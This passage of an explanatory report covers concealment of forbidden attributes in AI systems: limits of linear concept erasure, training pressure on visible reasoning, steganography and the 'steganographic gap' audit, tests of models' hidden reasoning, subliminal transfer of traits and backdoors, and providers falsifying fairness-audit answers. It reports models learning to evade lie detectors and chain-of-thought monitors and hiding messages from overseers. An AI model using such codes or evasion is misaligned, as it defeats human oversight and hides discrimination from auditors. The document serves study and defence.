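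Equal averages are enough because the standard measures of error are convex, so a linear predictor's average error over a group is never lower than its error on the group's average member. If the two groups have the same average member, any linear predictor gives the same output for both averages, so none can have a lower average error than the best constant guess. *LEACE* also proves the converse, that some linear predictor can do better if the averages differ.

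This guarantee covers only average error on a convex measure, not the share of correct answers. Suppose nine tenths of one group have the value 1 and the rest have −9, while everyone in the other group has 0. Both groups average zero, so the guarantee holds, and the usual way of fitting a linear classifier would produce the same guess for everyone. But a cut-off at 0.5 would identify nine tenths of the first group with no false alarms.

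The guarantee also applies only to the data used to calculate the edit, and it doesn't cover nonlinear detectors. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied LEACE to four image models' representations of celebrities' faces, using 85 pairs of attributes such as smiling and high cheekbones. A linear detector had an AUC of exactly 0.5 on the data used for the edit, as the proof requires. On new faces, its AUC was 0.54 to 0.55, while a small neural network's was 0.86 to 0.90.

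Another limit matters especially for lending. In the invented town, 20% of the riskier group default, compared with 10% of everyone else. Suppose a linear score is ten points higher for defaulters than for people who repay, in both groups. The riskier group's average would then be one point higher because it contains a larger share of defaulters. To make the averages equal, the edit has to lower that group's scores by one point relative to other people *with the same outcome*. Anyone who knows the outcomes can look for this difference. He and colleagues proved more generally that if S and the outcome are associated, no edit can give the linear guarantee both for the whole population and among people with the same outcome, unless it also destroys the linear signal that predicts the outcome.

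They found the same problem in 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to be hidden was whether the patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for the condition. After LEACE, a detector could still find the tubes among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUC of 0.77, compared with 0.87 before the edit. An auditor who tested all patients together might miss this, because a detector that saw only the edited data had an AUC of 0.80, lower than the 0.89 from knowing just the diagnosis. LEACE also reduced a linear model's AUC for the diagnosis from 0.91 to 0.73. A version of LEACE that equalises averages separately within each diagnosis kept that AUC at 0.87, and the strongest detector found the tubes about equally well after either edit.

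This limit may help explain an experiment in *LEACE*. The researchers erased gender from a language model's representations of short biographies, then used the edited representations to predict each person's profession. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between men and women in the same profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they refitted the profession classifier to the edited data, the gap rose to 0.158. This did not violate the guarantee, which does not cover differences within a profession.

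Researchers have tried to extend erasure to nonlinear detectors. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) calls this largely an open problem, and *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) says earlier methods offer only limited guarantees. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) erase an attribute gradually and measure how much useful information disappears with it. Less useful information was lost with more capable models, whose representations keep different attributes further apart. If the conjecture in *LEACE* is right, no practical method can guarantee protection from every possible detector. In the worst case, the data could contain S in encrypted form, and an eraser would have to break the encryption to find it.

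LEACE edits a model after training. If developers built the edit into training, the model could again adapt to it. *LEACE* left open whether the model would then encode S in a nonlinear form.

### Penalties on visible reasoning

Developers can also train a language model on the reasoning it writes out. OpenAI reported in *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) that penalising a model for visible plans to cheat on coding tasks reduced the cheating somewhat, but that the monitor reading its reasoning missed almost all of the cheating that remained. OpenAI advised other developers not to put strong pressure of this kind on a model's reasoning.

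Developers can also apply such pressure by accident. Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, criticises Anthropic for this in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT, or chain of thought, is the model's visible reasoning). OpenAI had similar accidents and looked for signs of damage. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood accepted that OpenAI's evidence ruled out a huge effect, but said it did not rule out a serious one.

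### When training removes the information

Penalties do not always lead to concealment. In *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought*, Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026) proposed that the outcome depends on whether the penalty conflicts with the task reward. The two conflict when a model cannot truthfully describe the steps that earn the reward without incurring the penalty. In experiments on two tasks, the reasoning became less informative when the rewards conflicted and stayed readable otherwise. Even with a conflict, only strong pressure produced the change, because the models strongly tended to reason openly.

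Credit scoring can contain the same kind of conflict. In the invented town, postcode predicts default only because it reveals the group. A system there that predicts default better than a constant guess can pass a detector of S only by encoding S in a form the detector misses. If good records of wealth and income made S redundant, training could discard S without reducing accuracy.

Elazar and Goldberg's results fit this account. When they made race and emoji sentiment correlate in the training data, so that race helped with the main task, a newly trained classifier recovered race 60.6% of the time after adversarial training, compared with 56.0% when the two were unrelated. But some information about race survived even when it was not useful, perhaps just because training had not finished removing it.

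Hiding information also requires room in the model's output. A map has many thousands of pixels whose exact shades don't matter to a viewer. A lender's system that gives each applicant one of two risk figures has far less room, and an overseer who knows S can compare the figures across groups. Adding noise or passing on fewer numbers reduces the room, but may also remove information the task needs.

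The detector's accuracy and the way the model learns also matter. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained small language models with a reward of 2 for a lie that a detector missed, 1 for the truth and −1 for a lie that it caught. If the detector catches a share p of lies, the average reward for a lie is 2 − 3p, which is less than the reward for the truth when p is above a third. But a model that found lies the detector always missed would get more reward than an honest one.

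When the models learned by trying out their own answers, some lied in more than 85% of their responses while evading the detector. The same method produced honest models if the detector caught enough lies, or if the training penalised large departures from the original model heavily enough. When the models instead learned from a fixed set of answers, which gave them less chance to discover undetected lies, they lied less than 25% of the time with realistic detectors. All the models had already been trained to be honest, so models without that training might behave differently.

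*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) concludes that a monitor's signal has to be strong enough to discourage the behaviour, but that if the signal dominates the reward, the model may mainly learn to evade the monitor.

Some of the damage seems reversible. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) took three models whose visible reasoning had become less informative and trained them further to increase the mutual information between the reasoning and the final output. This restored most or all of what a monitor had lost.

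## Defining and measuring steganography

The two map translators in the previous section came to share a code that nobody had planned. Cryptographers have studied deliberate codes of this kind for much longer, and their standard example is set in a prison. Two accomplices are held in cells far apart, and the warden's agents carry letters between them. The warden allows the letters only if everything in them is open to inspection, and also hopes to fool one of the prisoners with a forgery. The prisoners need to plan an escape, so they must use steganography, which means hiding the plan inside letters that look harmless. Encryption alone would not help them, because the warden would stop any letter that looked unreadable.

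The example comes from the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons, who summarises his result in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*. The prisoners add bits to each letter to prove who wrote it, and Simmons showed that these bits can also carry the hidden message. If there are 20 bits, a forger has about one chance in a million of guessing them all. If the prisoners use eight of the bits for their plan, the forger's chance rises to about one in 4,000, but the visible letter stays the same. Under quite reasonable conditions, detecting the hidden message can be made as hard as breaking the cipher behind the proof of authorship.

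### Closeness to innocent text

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the warden as a statistician who must decide whether a letter is innocent. Let P(m) be the probability that someone with nothing to hide writes the letter m, and Q(m) the probability that someone using the code writes it. Cachin measures the difference between them by their relative entropy, added up over all possible letters:

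D(P‖Q) = Σ P(m) · log₂ [P(m) / Q(m)]

The code is more secure the closer D is to zero. At zero, letters with and without hidden messages follow exactly the same pattern.

Suppose half of all innocent letters mention the weather, and the prisoners use a mention as their signal. If they signal in 90% of their letters, D is 0.74 bits per letter. A warden who accuses anyone who mentions the weather in at least 15 of 20 letters will catch 99% of the prisoners who use the code and wrongly accuse 2% of the others. But if the prisoners signal in a random half of their letters, D is zero, and the warden can learn nothing by counting mentions.

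### No innocent sample of reasoning

The warden in this example knows how often innocent letters mention the weather, but an overseer who reads a language model's reasoning has no such figure. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that collecting a sample of innocent reasoning is circular, because the overseer would first have to know which reasoning hides nothing. Borrowing a sample from another model is unreliable, since normal reasoning varies a lot with the model and its training.

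Some researchers instead ask a second model whether the reasoning looks suspicious or illegible. This check can flag harmless oddities and can miss a good code, which would look normal. OpenAI's o3 model, for example, has produced reasoning with very odd word choices, and it is unclear whether these are a harmless quirk or an attempt at a code.

Anwar and colleagues therefore look at what a message enables its reader to do. A prisoner who understands the letter will go to the wall on the right night, while a guard who reads it will not know when to go. This difference remains even if the code is perfectly secure by Cachin's definition.

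### Usable information

Mutual information does not distinguish between a reader who can understand a message and one who cannot. A letter in French describing an escape plan has the same mutual information with the plan as an accurate English translation, but it is useless to someone who knows no French. Usable information measures only what a reader with specified abilities can use.

Let K be what the reader already knows, M the message, and A the correct answer to a question that the auditor chooses. V is the set of methods available to the reader, which depends on their skill, computing power and any keys they hold. U is the highest average score that any of those methods can achieve. The usable information in the message is the improvement it makes possible:

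I(M → A | K) = U(A | K, M) − U(A | K)

An earlier version of this measure, from 2020, scored predicted probabilities and gave the result in bits. Anwar and colleagues allow any score. If the score is accuracy, usable information is measured in percentage points. Unlike mutual information, usable information can also increase when someone processes the message. For example, translating the French letter adds no information about the plan, but lets more people use the information it already contains.

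### The steganographic gap

To look for a code, the auditor gives the same message to two models. The receiver is the possible insider, which may know the code. The sentinel is a trusted model of comparable ability that does not. The steganographic gap is the difference between what they gain from the message:

gap = I(receiver) − I(sentinel)

Suppose both models are right 50% of the time without the message. With it, the receiver is right 80% of the time and the sentinel 55%. The message gives the receiver 30 points of usable information and the sentinel 5, so the gap is 25 points. The normalised gap is 25 divided by the receiver's 30, so five sixths of the usable information is hidden from the sentinel.

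The auditor compares gains because the two models may differ in skill. If the receiver goes from 60% to 65% and the sentinel from 50% to 55%, the receiver finishes ten points ahead, but both gain five points, so the gap is zero.

A model that reasons in writing before it answers is both sender and receiver. An auditor can show the finished reasoning to that model and to the sentinel, tell both to answer immediately, and compare the results. This works only if the auditor can intercept the message and test the models' responses safely. The message must also have its effect during the test, because the auditor would find no gap if a model acted on a hidden message only months later.

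### Tests with known codes

Current models are not very good at steganography, so Anwar and colleagues created the codes themselves and checked whether the gap behaved as it should. In one experiment, a model wrote out its reasoning on maths problems, general knowledge questions and a task that required tracking coin flips. The receiver saw the original reasoning, while the sentinel saw a copy with some of the words scrambled by a simple cipher. The normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 when no words were scrambled to 1 when all of them were.

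In another experiment, they trained models to use code words in the coin task. The sentinels were models that knew all, some or none of the code words.

| Code words the receiver uses | Code words the sentinel knows | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
| Four | None | 0.92 |
| Two | None | 0.70 |
| Four | Two of the four | 0.29 |
| Four | All four | About 0 |

The sentinel lacks two words in both the second and third rows, but the gaps are very different. An auditor therefore has to measure how well a sentinel reads a message rather than infer it from how much of the code the sentinel knows. When the researchers made sentinels reason for longer about the two-word code, the sentinels worked out its meaning more often and the gap shrank.

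The choice of sentinel can also affect the size of the gap. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher while writing programs with a secret trigger, then tested whether other models could find the trigger from the reasoning. The gap grew as GPT-4.1 received more training, but it was smaller with sentinels based on GPT-4.1 than with the newer GPT-5. Models from the same family may be better at reading one another's codes, although GPT-5's stricter safeguards could also explain the difference.

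The gap depends just as much on the question the auditor asks. One cipher scrambled words but left numbers unchanged. When the auditor asked for the answer to a maths problem, the gap was close to zero, because the numbers were enough to solve it. The gap rose sharply when the auditor asked whether the reasoning included a remark about being tested. An auditor who asks the wrong question can miss a code completely. Anwar and colleagues suggest asking a range of questions based on specific threats.

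Even a large gap does not prove that anyone hid anything, because the sentinel may be less capable than the receiver. The gap is stronger evidence if it persists with several strong sentinels. A receiver that recognised the test could also do badly on purpose to reduce the gap. Anwar and colleagues think this would be difficult, because the receiver would have to match the performance of a sentinel whose identity the auditor can keep secret. They did not test a receiver that tried to do this.

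### Proxies and codes

The following extension uses the gap as a general test for proxies, which Anwar and colleagues did not propose, and the figures in the table are invented. The message is whatever one part of a decision process passes to another, such as a risk score, a summary of an application or a written explanation. The hidden content is S, so the auditor asks which group the applicant belongs to. The receiver is the part of the system that acts on the message, and the sentinel is a comparable model trained by someone else.

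| Message | Receiver's accuracy in guessing S | Sentinel's accuracy in guessing S | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode in the invented town | 50% → 90% | 50% → 90% | 0 |
| Score with a private code for S | 50% → 90% | 50% → 60% | 30 points |
| Score unrelated to S | 50% → 50% | 50% → 50% | 0 |

The receiver learns as much about S from postcode as from the private code, but the gap for postcode is zero because anyone with the town's records can learn who lives where. A system can therefore use proxies and still have a gap of zero, so the auditor also needs to measure the sentinel's own gain, which is 40 points for postcode. This essentially means training a second model to predict S from the inputs, and the gap is then how much that model missed.

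An ordinary proxy is linked to the forbidden attribute S without any code or second party. Segregation, for example, links postcode to race whether or not any lender uses the link, and outsiders can find it in a census. A code depends on a rule that the sender and receiver share, and the link it creates with S may exist only in their messages, in which case public data would not reveal it.

This distinction becomes less clear once the auditor has labelled examples. Given thousands of applicants' scores labelled by race, a sentinel could learn a simple, unchanging code much as it would any other correlation. The code would then be a proxy that was hard to find. The 25 weak clues from the section on inputs follow no private rule, but a sentinel that had never seen labelled records might fail to infer race from them. The auditor would then measure a gap although nobody had hidden anything. To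 avoid this, the auditor could train the sentinel on the same applicants' records as the receiver, but not on the system's internal messages.

Intent does not separate the two cases either. The map translators used a code without any intent, and an employer who deliberately uses postal codes to keep out an ethnic group isn't encoding anything.

One of Anwar and colleagues' experiments falls between a proxy and a code. They used artificial loan applications in which the correct decision was always to reject English applicants and accept Welsh ones. A model summarised each application, then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers trained it to write negatively about English applicants and positively about Welsh ones, and penalised any explicit mention of nationality. Its decisions were right about 90% of the time, while comparing income with expenses gave the correct decision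 only 70% of the time, so the summaries must have conveyed some information about nationality.

The sentinel was the same model before this training. Both models predicted the correct decision from the summaries 88% of the time, but the sentinel gained more from reading them. There was no positive gap, because any capable model can recognise a negative tone. The summaries were therefore not steganographic by Anwar and colleagues' definition.

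When the researchers asked for the applicant's nationality instead, the trained model was right 44% of the time and the sentinel 46%, so neither seemed to get any usable information from the summaries. But nationality and the correct decision always matched in these data, so someone who knew this could have turned the sentinel's predictions of the decision into guesses about nationality that were right 88% of the time. An auditor looking for a proxy should therefore ask about the decision as well as S. The auditor could also run a paired-input test by changing only the nationality on an application, having the system write a new summary, and checking whether the decision changed.

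A proxy that anyone can read may also develop into a code. Anwar and colleagues took the loan task from earlier work. In that work, a model first learned to use tone as a proxy and then, after much more training, switched to a private scheme that it could read better than an outside model could.

### Private codes and rewritten summaries

In another test, Anwar and colleagues taught a model six private codes for conveying nationality in loan summaries. Two codes affected the formatting, two the wording and two the meaning. They trained a sentinel on 1,500 ordinary summaries. It judged ordinary summaries correctly 68% of the time, close to the 70% possible without knowing nationality. On the coded summaries, the receiver was right every time and the sentinel was right 48% to 74% of the time, which gave gaps of 27 to 52 points.

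Part of the largest gap was measurement error. The coded summaries were in a style new to the sentinel, and it accepted nearly everyone. Asking it to first rewrite each summary in its own style raised its accuracy from 48% to 65%, which would reduce the gap from 52 points to about 35. An auditor who skipped this step would have overestimated how much was hidden.

Rewriting is also a common defence against codes. Anthropic has used it to test for them by training one copy of a model on the original reasoning and another on a rewritten version. If the second copy does worse, the original may have contained a code. In Anwar and colleagues' experiment, a light rewrite failed to remove five of the six codes. A heavier rewrite disrupted the codes in formatting and wording, but it also damaged the content of 16% of the summaries, in one case turning an applicant's annual expenses into monthly ones.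 The codes carried by meaning survived both rewrites, since a faithful rewrite preserves meaning. A drop in performance after rewriting might therefore come from lost facts, and the test might miss a code that survives the rewrite.

These were artificial codes in artificial applications. Codes that emerge during ordinary training may be less precise and easier to disrupt.

### How well current models can hide information

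Hiding a message that someone supplies is different from reasoning in hidden form. To reason in hidden form, a model has to work through a problem while appearing to write about something else, and use the hidden steps to reach its answer.

*NEST* (Karpov, 2026) tested the simpler skill by asking 34 models to hide a sequence of numbers in an ordinary answer. Claude Opus 4.5 did best. With sequences of four digits in total, it hid 92% of the numbers correctly and got the whole sequence right 54% of the time. With 50 digits, it hid only 12% of the numbers correctly. A monitor that did not know the scheme seldom detected the hidden numbers. In a closer look at three leading models, it missed at least 88% of the hidden sequences.

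To test hidden reasoning, Karpov chose problems that five newer models could usually solve with open reasoning but not without it. An attempt counted as a success only if the hidden answer was right, the monitor noticed nothing, and the model failed the same problem both when it answered directly and when it first wrote 400 full stops, which was a test of whether producing more text was enough. No model succeeded on more than 11% of any type of problem, and most pairings of a model with a type of problem produced no successes. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 128 problems with the full stops that it failed to solve covertly, and the reverse never happened. Karpov only prompted the models, and training them might have produced better results.

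Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, also trained models to use steganography. Within about 100 training steps, one model rewarded for success learned to hide values it was given. After 760 steps of training in hidden reasoning, it still encoded only 69% of the intermediate results correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Of six models trained on worked examples instead, some learned hidden reasoning, but they needed 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as they had for hiding supplied values. The others did not learn it in the time allowed.

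In one clear exception, models learned to reason covertly much more easily when the visible task was a packing puzzle with many arbitrary choices. GPT-5.5 was the only one of nine models to do so from instructions and examples alone. It got the hidden problem right 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it could not write any steps. A large Qwen model that had been told the scheme learned to use it even when the researchers rewarded only the final answer.

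Schulz and colleagues suggest that arbitrary choices let the model concentrate on the hidden problem. They warn that records of AI agents at work contain many such choices, including variable names in code. They applied their strongest training methods mainly to small and medium-sized models, and developers have released more capable models since the July 2026 tests.

Testing only whether a message gets through can also mislead. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (2026) examined senders and receivers separately. Some receivers missed messages whose presence a program could verify, while others kept giving the original message after the researchers changed it. A correct answer therefore does not prove that the receiver read the code. An auditor can check this by altering the message and seeing whether the answer changes.

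Hidden reasoning is difficult, but that is only slightly reassuring for forbidden attributes, because a system can pass on S by hiding a single yes or no for each applicant. Models are already fairly good at hiding short messages. In the artificial loan data, that one bit would raise the accuracy of decisions from 70% to 100%.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Information can also pass between models without either following an agreed scheme. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) describes an experiment in which Alex Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model, GPT-4.1, to favour a particular animal or tree, then had it produce only numbers. They trained a "student" model on those numbers. When asked for its favourite, the student named the teacher's more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had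 no favourite. They call this subliminal learning.

Harmful traits can pass from teacher to student in the same way. A student model trained on numbers generated by a misaligned teacher model gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations. The effect occurred mainly when the teacher and student were the same model, and its mechanism is unclear.

Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a training method that saves compute by adjusting a small set of added numbers instead of the whole model. Some of the clearest results came from training through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI does not disclose which method that service uses. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the effect as apparently brittle. But *On Mitigation of Subliminal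 Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that traits can still transfer after the data has been faithfully paraphrased.

A teacher model can pass on more than simple preferences to a student model. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small, randomly generated neural network. A student trained on the teacher's unrelated text became substantially better at the same task, though not as good as the teacher. Teachers also passed on backdoors (behaviours set off by a particular trigger) and a tendency to cheat at chess. How much the students picked up depended heavily on the details of training.

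Subliminal learning differs from the codes that the steganographic gap is meant to detect, because a student model acquires a lasting trait by training on a lot of data rather than learning something from one message. A preference for owls is not a fact about an individual applicant, so these experiments do not show that a system could pass on each applicant's race in this way. But a prejudice against a group is a lasting trait, so a lender's model trained on another model's output might acquire one from data that never mention the group.

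Checking the data for references to race would not prevent this, and a sentinel from a different model family might be unaffected by the data. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) offers a method for finding a transferred trait without knowing in advance what it is, but tests it on only one small model. The method also assumes that the trait shows up consistently across tasks, so it might miss a prejudice that appeared only in lending decisions.

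## Auditing a provider that can falsify its answers

A firm can hide its use of race simply by falsifying its answers to an audit. If a regulator sends it 400 test applications, the firm can run them through its usual system and change a few of the answers before returning them, while real applicants continue to get the original decisions. Computer scientists call this fairwashing. An auditor with black-box access sees only the answers, and the firm usually knows which questions come from the auditor. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* that regulators currently have to notify a platform before they audit it.

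The firm has to know each applicant's group to choose which answers to falsify. A lender whose data has no race column can often guess race from names, so it can use one proxy to hide its use of another.

### Two false answers in 400

Suppose the auditor measures the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' approval rates, and fails any lender whose gap exceeds five percentage points. The test set is balanced, with 200 applications from each group. Changing one answer moves one group's approval rate by half a point, so a lender with a gap of six points can pass by changing two answers. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, give the general rule for the minimum number:

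false answers needed = (true gap − permitted gap) × size of the smaller group, rounded up

Unbalanced test sets make falsification even easier. If only 40 of the 400 applications come from the smaller group, one false answer moves that group's rate by 2.5 points, which is enough to hide the excess.

### Check questions

An auditor can catch some of this by including questions whose true answers it already knows. Let n be the number of questions in the audit, m the number the provider answers falsely and k the number of check questions. Let q be the chance that a check question goes unrecognised, since a provider that recognises one will answer it truthfully. Godinot and colleagues calculate the chance of catching the provider as

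P(caught) = 1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

Each check question has a qm/n chance of exposing a false answer, so the chance that it exposes nothing is 1 − qm/n. The chance that all k questions expose nothing is (1 − qm/n)^k.

| False answers in 400 | Gap they hide in a balanced set | Chance of detection with 20 check questions, none recognised | Chance if the provider recognises half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 point | 10% | 5% |
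| 10 | 5 points | 40% | 22% |
| 40 | 20 points | 88% | 64% |

Check questions therefore work well against a provider that must falsify many answers, but badly against one that is only slightly over the limit. To have a 90% chance of catching a provider that falsifies two of its 400 answers, the auditor would have to know the true answers to about 270 of the questions, and would then hardly need the provider's answers.

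The "true answer" here must be what the system tells its ordinary customers. Godinot and colleagues suggest getting it through the provider's public service or from human labellers, but human labels can lead to false accusations. One model in their experiments predicted credit card defaults correctly 82% of the time. If an auditor checked 20 of its answers against what the borrowers did, three or four would be wrong even if the provider were honest.

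### Meta's ad library

A provider may also work out for itself what an auditor will ask. Meta runs a public library of Facebook and Instagram ads that anyone can search by keyword. In 2024 Japanese regulators were using it to look for scam ads, and Meta feared that Japan would force it to verify every advertiser's identity. In December 2025 Reuters described Meta's response from internal documents (The Pulitzer Prizes, *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*). Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used to find fraudulent ads in the library, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. Their stated aim was to make such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". According to one memo, staff had found fewer than 100 such ads in a week, and none in the last four days.

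Japan did not impose the rule. According to Carrier Management (2025), a trade publication that also carried the Reuters report, Meta then compiled keyword lists for other countries, and one document described the lists as "meant to mimic what regulators may search for".

Meta spokesperson Andy Stone told Reuters that removing scam ads from the library was not misleading, because Meta also removes them from its platforms. Stone said that fewer scam ads in the library means fewer on the platforms, and that users' reports of scams had halved in the past year.

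Stone's reply is correct but incomplete. Meta did delete the ads, so it did not falsify any search result. But the regulators were using a few searches to judge how common scams were across the platforms, and once staff had removed the scam ads those searches returned, the results made scams look rarer than they were. Smalley (2026), in *European Commission*, reports that in December 2026 the commission reached a preliminary finding that Meta had broken EU law by failing to protect users from scam ads.

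### Hiding the questions in a larger set

Godinot and colleagues, who cite the Meta case, propose "oblivious auditing," in which the provider never learns which questions count toward the audit.

1. The provider and the auditor agree on a large set of applications, say 2,000, that resembles the people who really apply.
2. The provider runs its system on all 2,000 and stores the answers. It sends the auditor a short digital fingerprint of them, so that it cannot change an answer later without the auditor noticing.
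3. The auditor chooses 400 of the applications at random and fetches their answers by private information retrieval, a cryptographic method of reading an item in a database without revealing to its owner which item.
4. The auditor calculates the gap from those 400 answers.

Private information retrieval depends on a type of encryption that lets people do arithmetic on numbers they cannot read. Suppose the database holds four answers, 0, 1, 1 and 0, and the auditor wants the third. The auditor encrypts the list 0, 0, 1, 0 and sends it to the provider, which sees four unreadable numbers. The provider multiplies each answer by the number in the same position and adds up the results. Every product except the third is zero, so the total equals the third answer, but it is still encrypted, so only the auditor can read it. Because the provider processes all four answers in the same way, it learns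 nothing about which one the auditor wanted.

Retrieval took about a millisecond per query with a 128-kilobyte database, which has room for about a million yes-or-no answers, and 3.6 seconds with an eight-gigabyte one. These times don't include preparation or running the system on the whole set. The auditor still sees only 400 answers, which matters to a provider that wants to keep its model secret.

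### How much harder this makes lying

A provider that does not know which 400 answers count has to make the whole set look fair. It also needs a safety margin, because a random 400 may show a larger gap than the full 2,000. Let g be the size of the smaller group among the audited applications, G its size in the large set, and δ the risk of failing that the provider will accept. Godinot and colleagues prove that the provider can pass with a probability of at least 1 − δ by falsifying this many answers:

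(true gap − permitted gap + √(2 ln(4/δ) / g)) × G

With balanced groups and a 5% risk of failing, the square root is 0.209, which gives a safety margin of about 21 percentage points. To hide one percentage point, the provider would falsify (0.01 + 0.209) × 1,000 answers, or 220 after rounding up.

Godinot and colleagues present this as a lower bound on the effort of cheating, but their proof shows only that 220 false answers are enough. It doesn't rule out a smaller number. If the system approves about half of each group, a standard statistical approximation suggests that about 84 would be enough. A provider that accepts an even chance of passing needs only ten, the same proportion as in an ordinary audit.

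| Audit of 400 answers, one point to hide | False answers | Share of the set | Chance that 20 unrecognised check questions catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary audit | 2 of 400 | 0.5% | 10% |
| Oblivious audit, number from the proof | 220 of 2,000 | 11% | 90% |
| Oblivious audit, approximate number for a 95% chance of passing | 84 of 2,000 | 4.2% | 58% |
| Oblivious audit, even chance of passing | 10 of 2,000 | 0.5% | 10% |

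The extra protection comes from random variation in the audited sample, so it depends on how much the provider fears failing. The protection also shrinks as the sample grows, although a larger sample measures the gap better.

Godinot and colleagues applied their formulas to models trained on three datasets. They assumed that the provider wanted to hide half of its gap, that the auditor retrieved half of the larger set, and that each check question had an 80% chance of going unrecognised. The table shows three of their seven settings, with 50 check questions.

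| Prediction and attribute | False answers, ordinary audit | False answers, oblivious audit | Detection, ordinary audit | Detection, oblivious audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending, race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| Credit card default, gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Detection roughly doubled where it had been low, but much of this increase comes from how false answers were counted. In all seven settings, the safety margin in the formula was larger than the permitted gap, so the provider could not reach the 80% chance of passing that it was assumed to want. The count was therefore the number of answers it would have to falsify to remove the gap completely, which takes twice the share of false answers that removing half the gap does.

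Detection stayed very low for hate speech because the gap was under one point and the smaller group made up 8% of the set. Godinot and colleagues recommend large sets with enough people from each group.

The provider also knows the larger set, so it can treat anyone outside that set differently. With a stronger protocol, the auditor could send its own encrypted questions, and the provider could run the model on them without reading them. That would remove the need for a shared set, but running a model on encrypted data takes far more computing power and often requires changes to the model.

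### Outcomes that only the auditor knows

A 2025 method by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tests whether a provider's answers are believable. The auditor collects cases with known outcomes and decides how many mistakes an honest system might make on them. A provider that falsifies answers to look fair will usually make more mistakes than that.

Suppose the auditor has 400 past loans, 200 from each group, and expects an honest lender to misjudge at most 80. The lender's real system misjudges 72. Even if every false answer adds a mistake, the lender can falsify eight answers without exceeding 80 mistakes, which is enough to hide a gap of four percentage points between the groups. To hide a ten-point gap, it would need 20 false answers, which would bring its mistakes to 92 and alert the auditor.

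This works only if the provider does not know the outcomes. A lender that knew them could falsify the answers its system got wrong, and so appear both fairer and more accurate. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove more generally that if a provider knows which sets of answers the auditor would believe, it can always choose one that also passes the fairness test. The auditor therefore cannot use a public dataset or the lender's own old loans.

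The auditor must also be able to trust the outcomes. If past discrimination has distorted them, an honest lender whose decisions are fair may seem to make too many mistakes.

### A second source of answers

Auditors can also compare what a provider tells them with what it tells everyone else. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, show that some comparison of this kind is necessary. A provider that knows the questions and the fairness measure can look for a set of answers that passes. Such a set exists in any useful audit, because otherwise every provider would fail. If the provider submits it, the auditor cannot tell from the answers alone that they are false.

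For a lender, the second source might be decisions that real applicants received and passed on to the auditor. The two sources seldom match perfectly. In one experiment with the Adult income data, the auditor had to guess each person's gender from their name and was right 94.2% of the time. In 127 comparisons, an honest provider would have about seven mismatches from wrong guesses alone, while a provider that had falsified a tenth of the answers would have about 19.

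A provider must falsify a minimum number of answers to pass the fairness test, and doing so creates mismatches, so the auditor can calculate how many comparisons it needs. In the experiment, the auditor caught the manipulation 70% of the time with 127 comparisons out of 750 queries.

The auditor must measure the accuracy of the matching without the provider's help. If the provider persuaded the auditor that names indicate gender correctly only 85% of the time, the auditor would expect 19 mismatches from an honest firm and see nothing wrong. The provider must also be unable to tell which members of the public are working with the auditor.

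During the 2024 European Parliament elections, researchers compared the data TikTok supplied through its official interface for researchers with what its public site showed, and found significant differences. Such a mismatch does not prove bad faith, because data services also contain ordinary errors.

### Switching systems after the audit

A firm might answer every question truthfully and then switch to a different system. *Active Fairness Auditing* (2022) defined what an audit must do to withstand this. The auditor's estimate must stay close to the true gap of any new system that would give the same answers to the same questions.

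Verma, Padala and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how far a limited audit falls short of that standard. Suppose there are 1,000 people in each of two groups and the certified system approves 500 in each, so there is no gap. To create the largest possible gap afterwards, the firm would approve the 500 people it had refused in one group and refuse the 500 it had approved in the other. It would have to leave any decision the auditor had seen unchanged. If N is the number of decisions the firm would like to change, B the number the auditor can inspect and s the size of the larger group, the firm can always widen the gap by at least

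(N − B) / s

With N = 1,000 and B = 400, the firm can widen the gap by 60 percentage points, even if the auditor asks only about decisions that the firm would like to change. An auditor who also wants an accurate estimate of the current gap must ask about other decisions too. If half the questions must come from each group and the estimate must be within five points of the true gap, the firm can widen the gap by 79 points.

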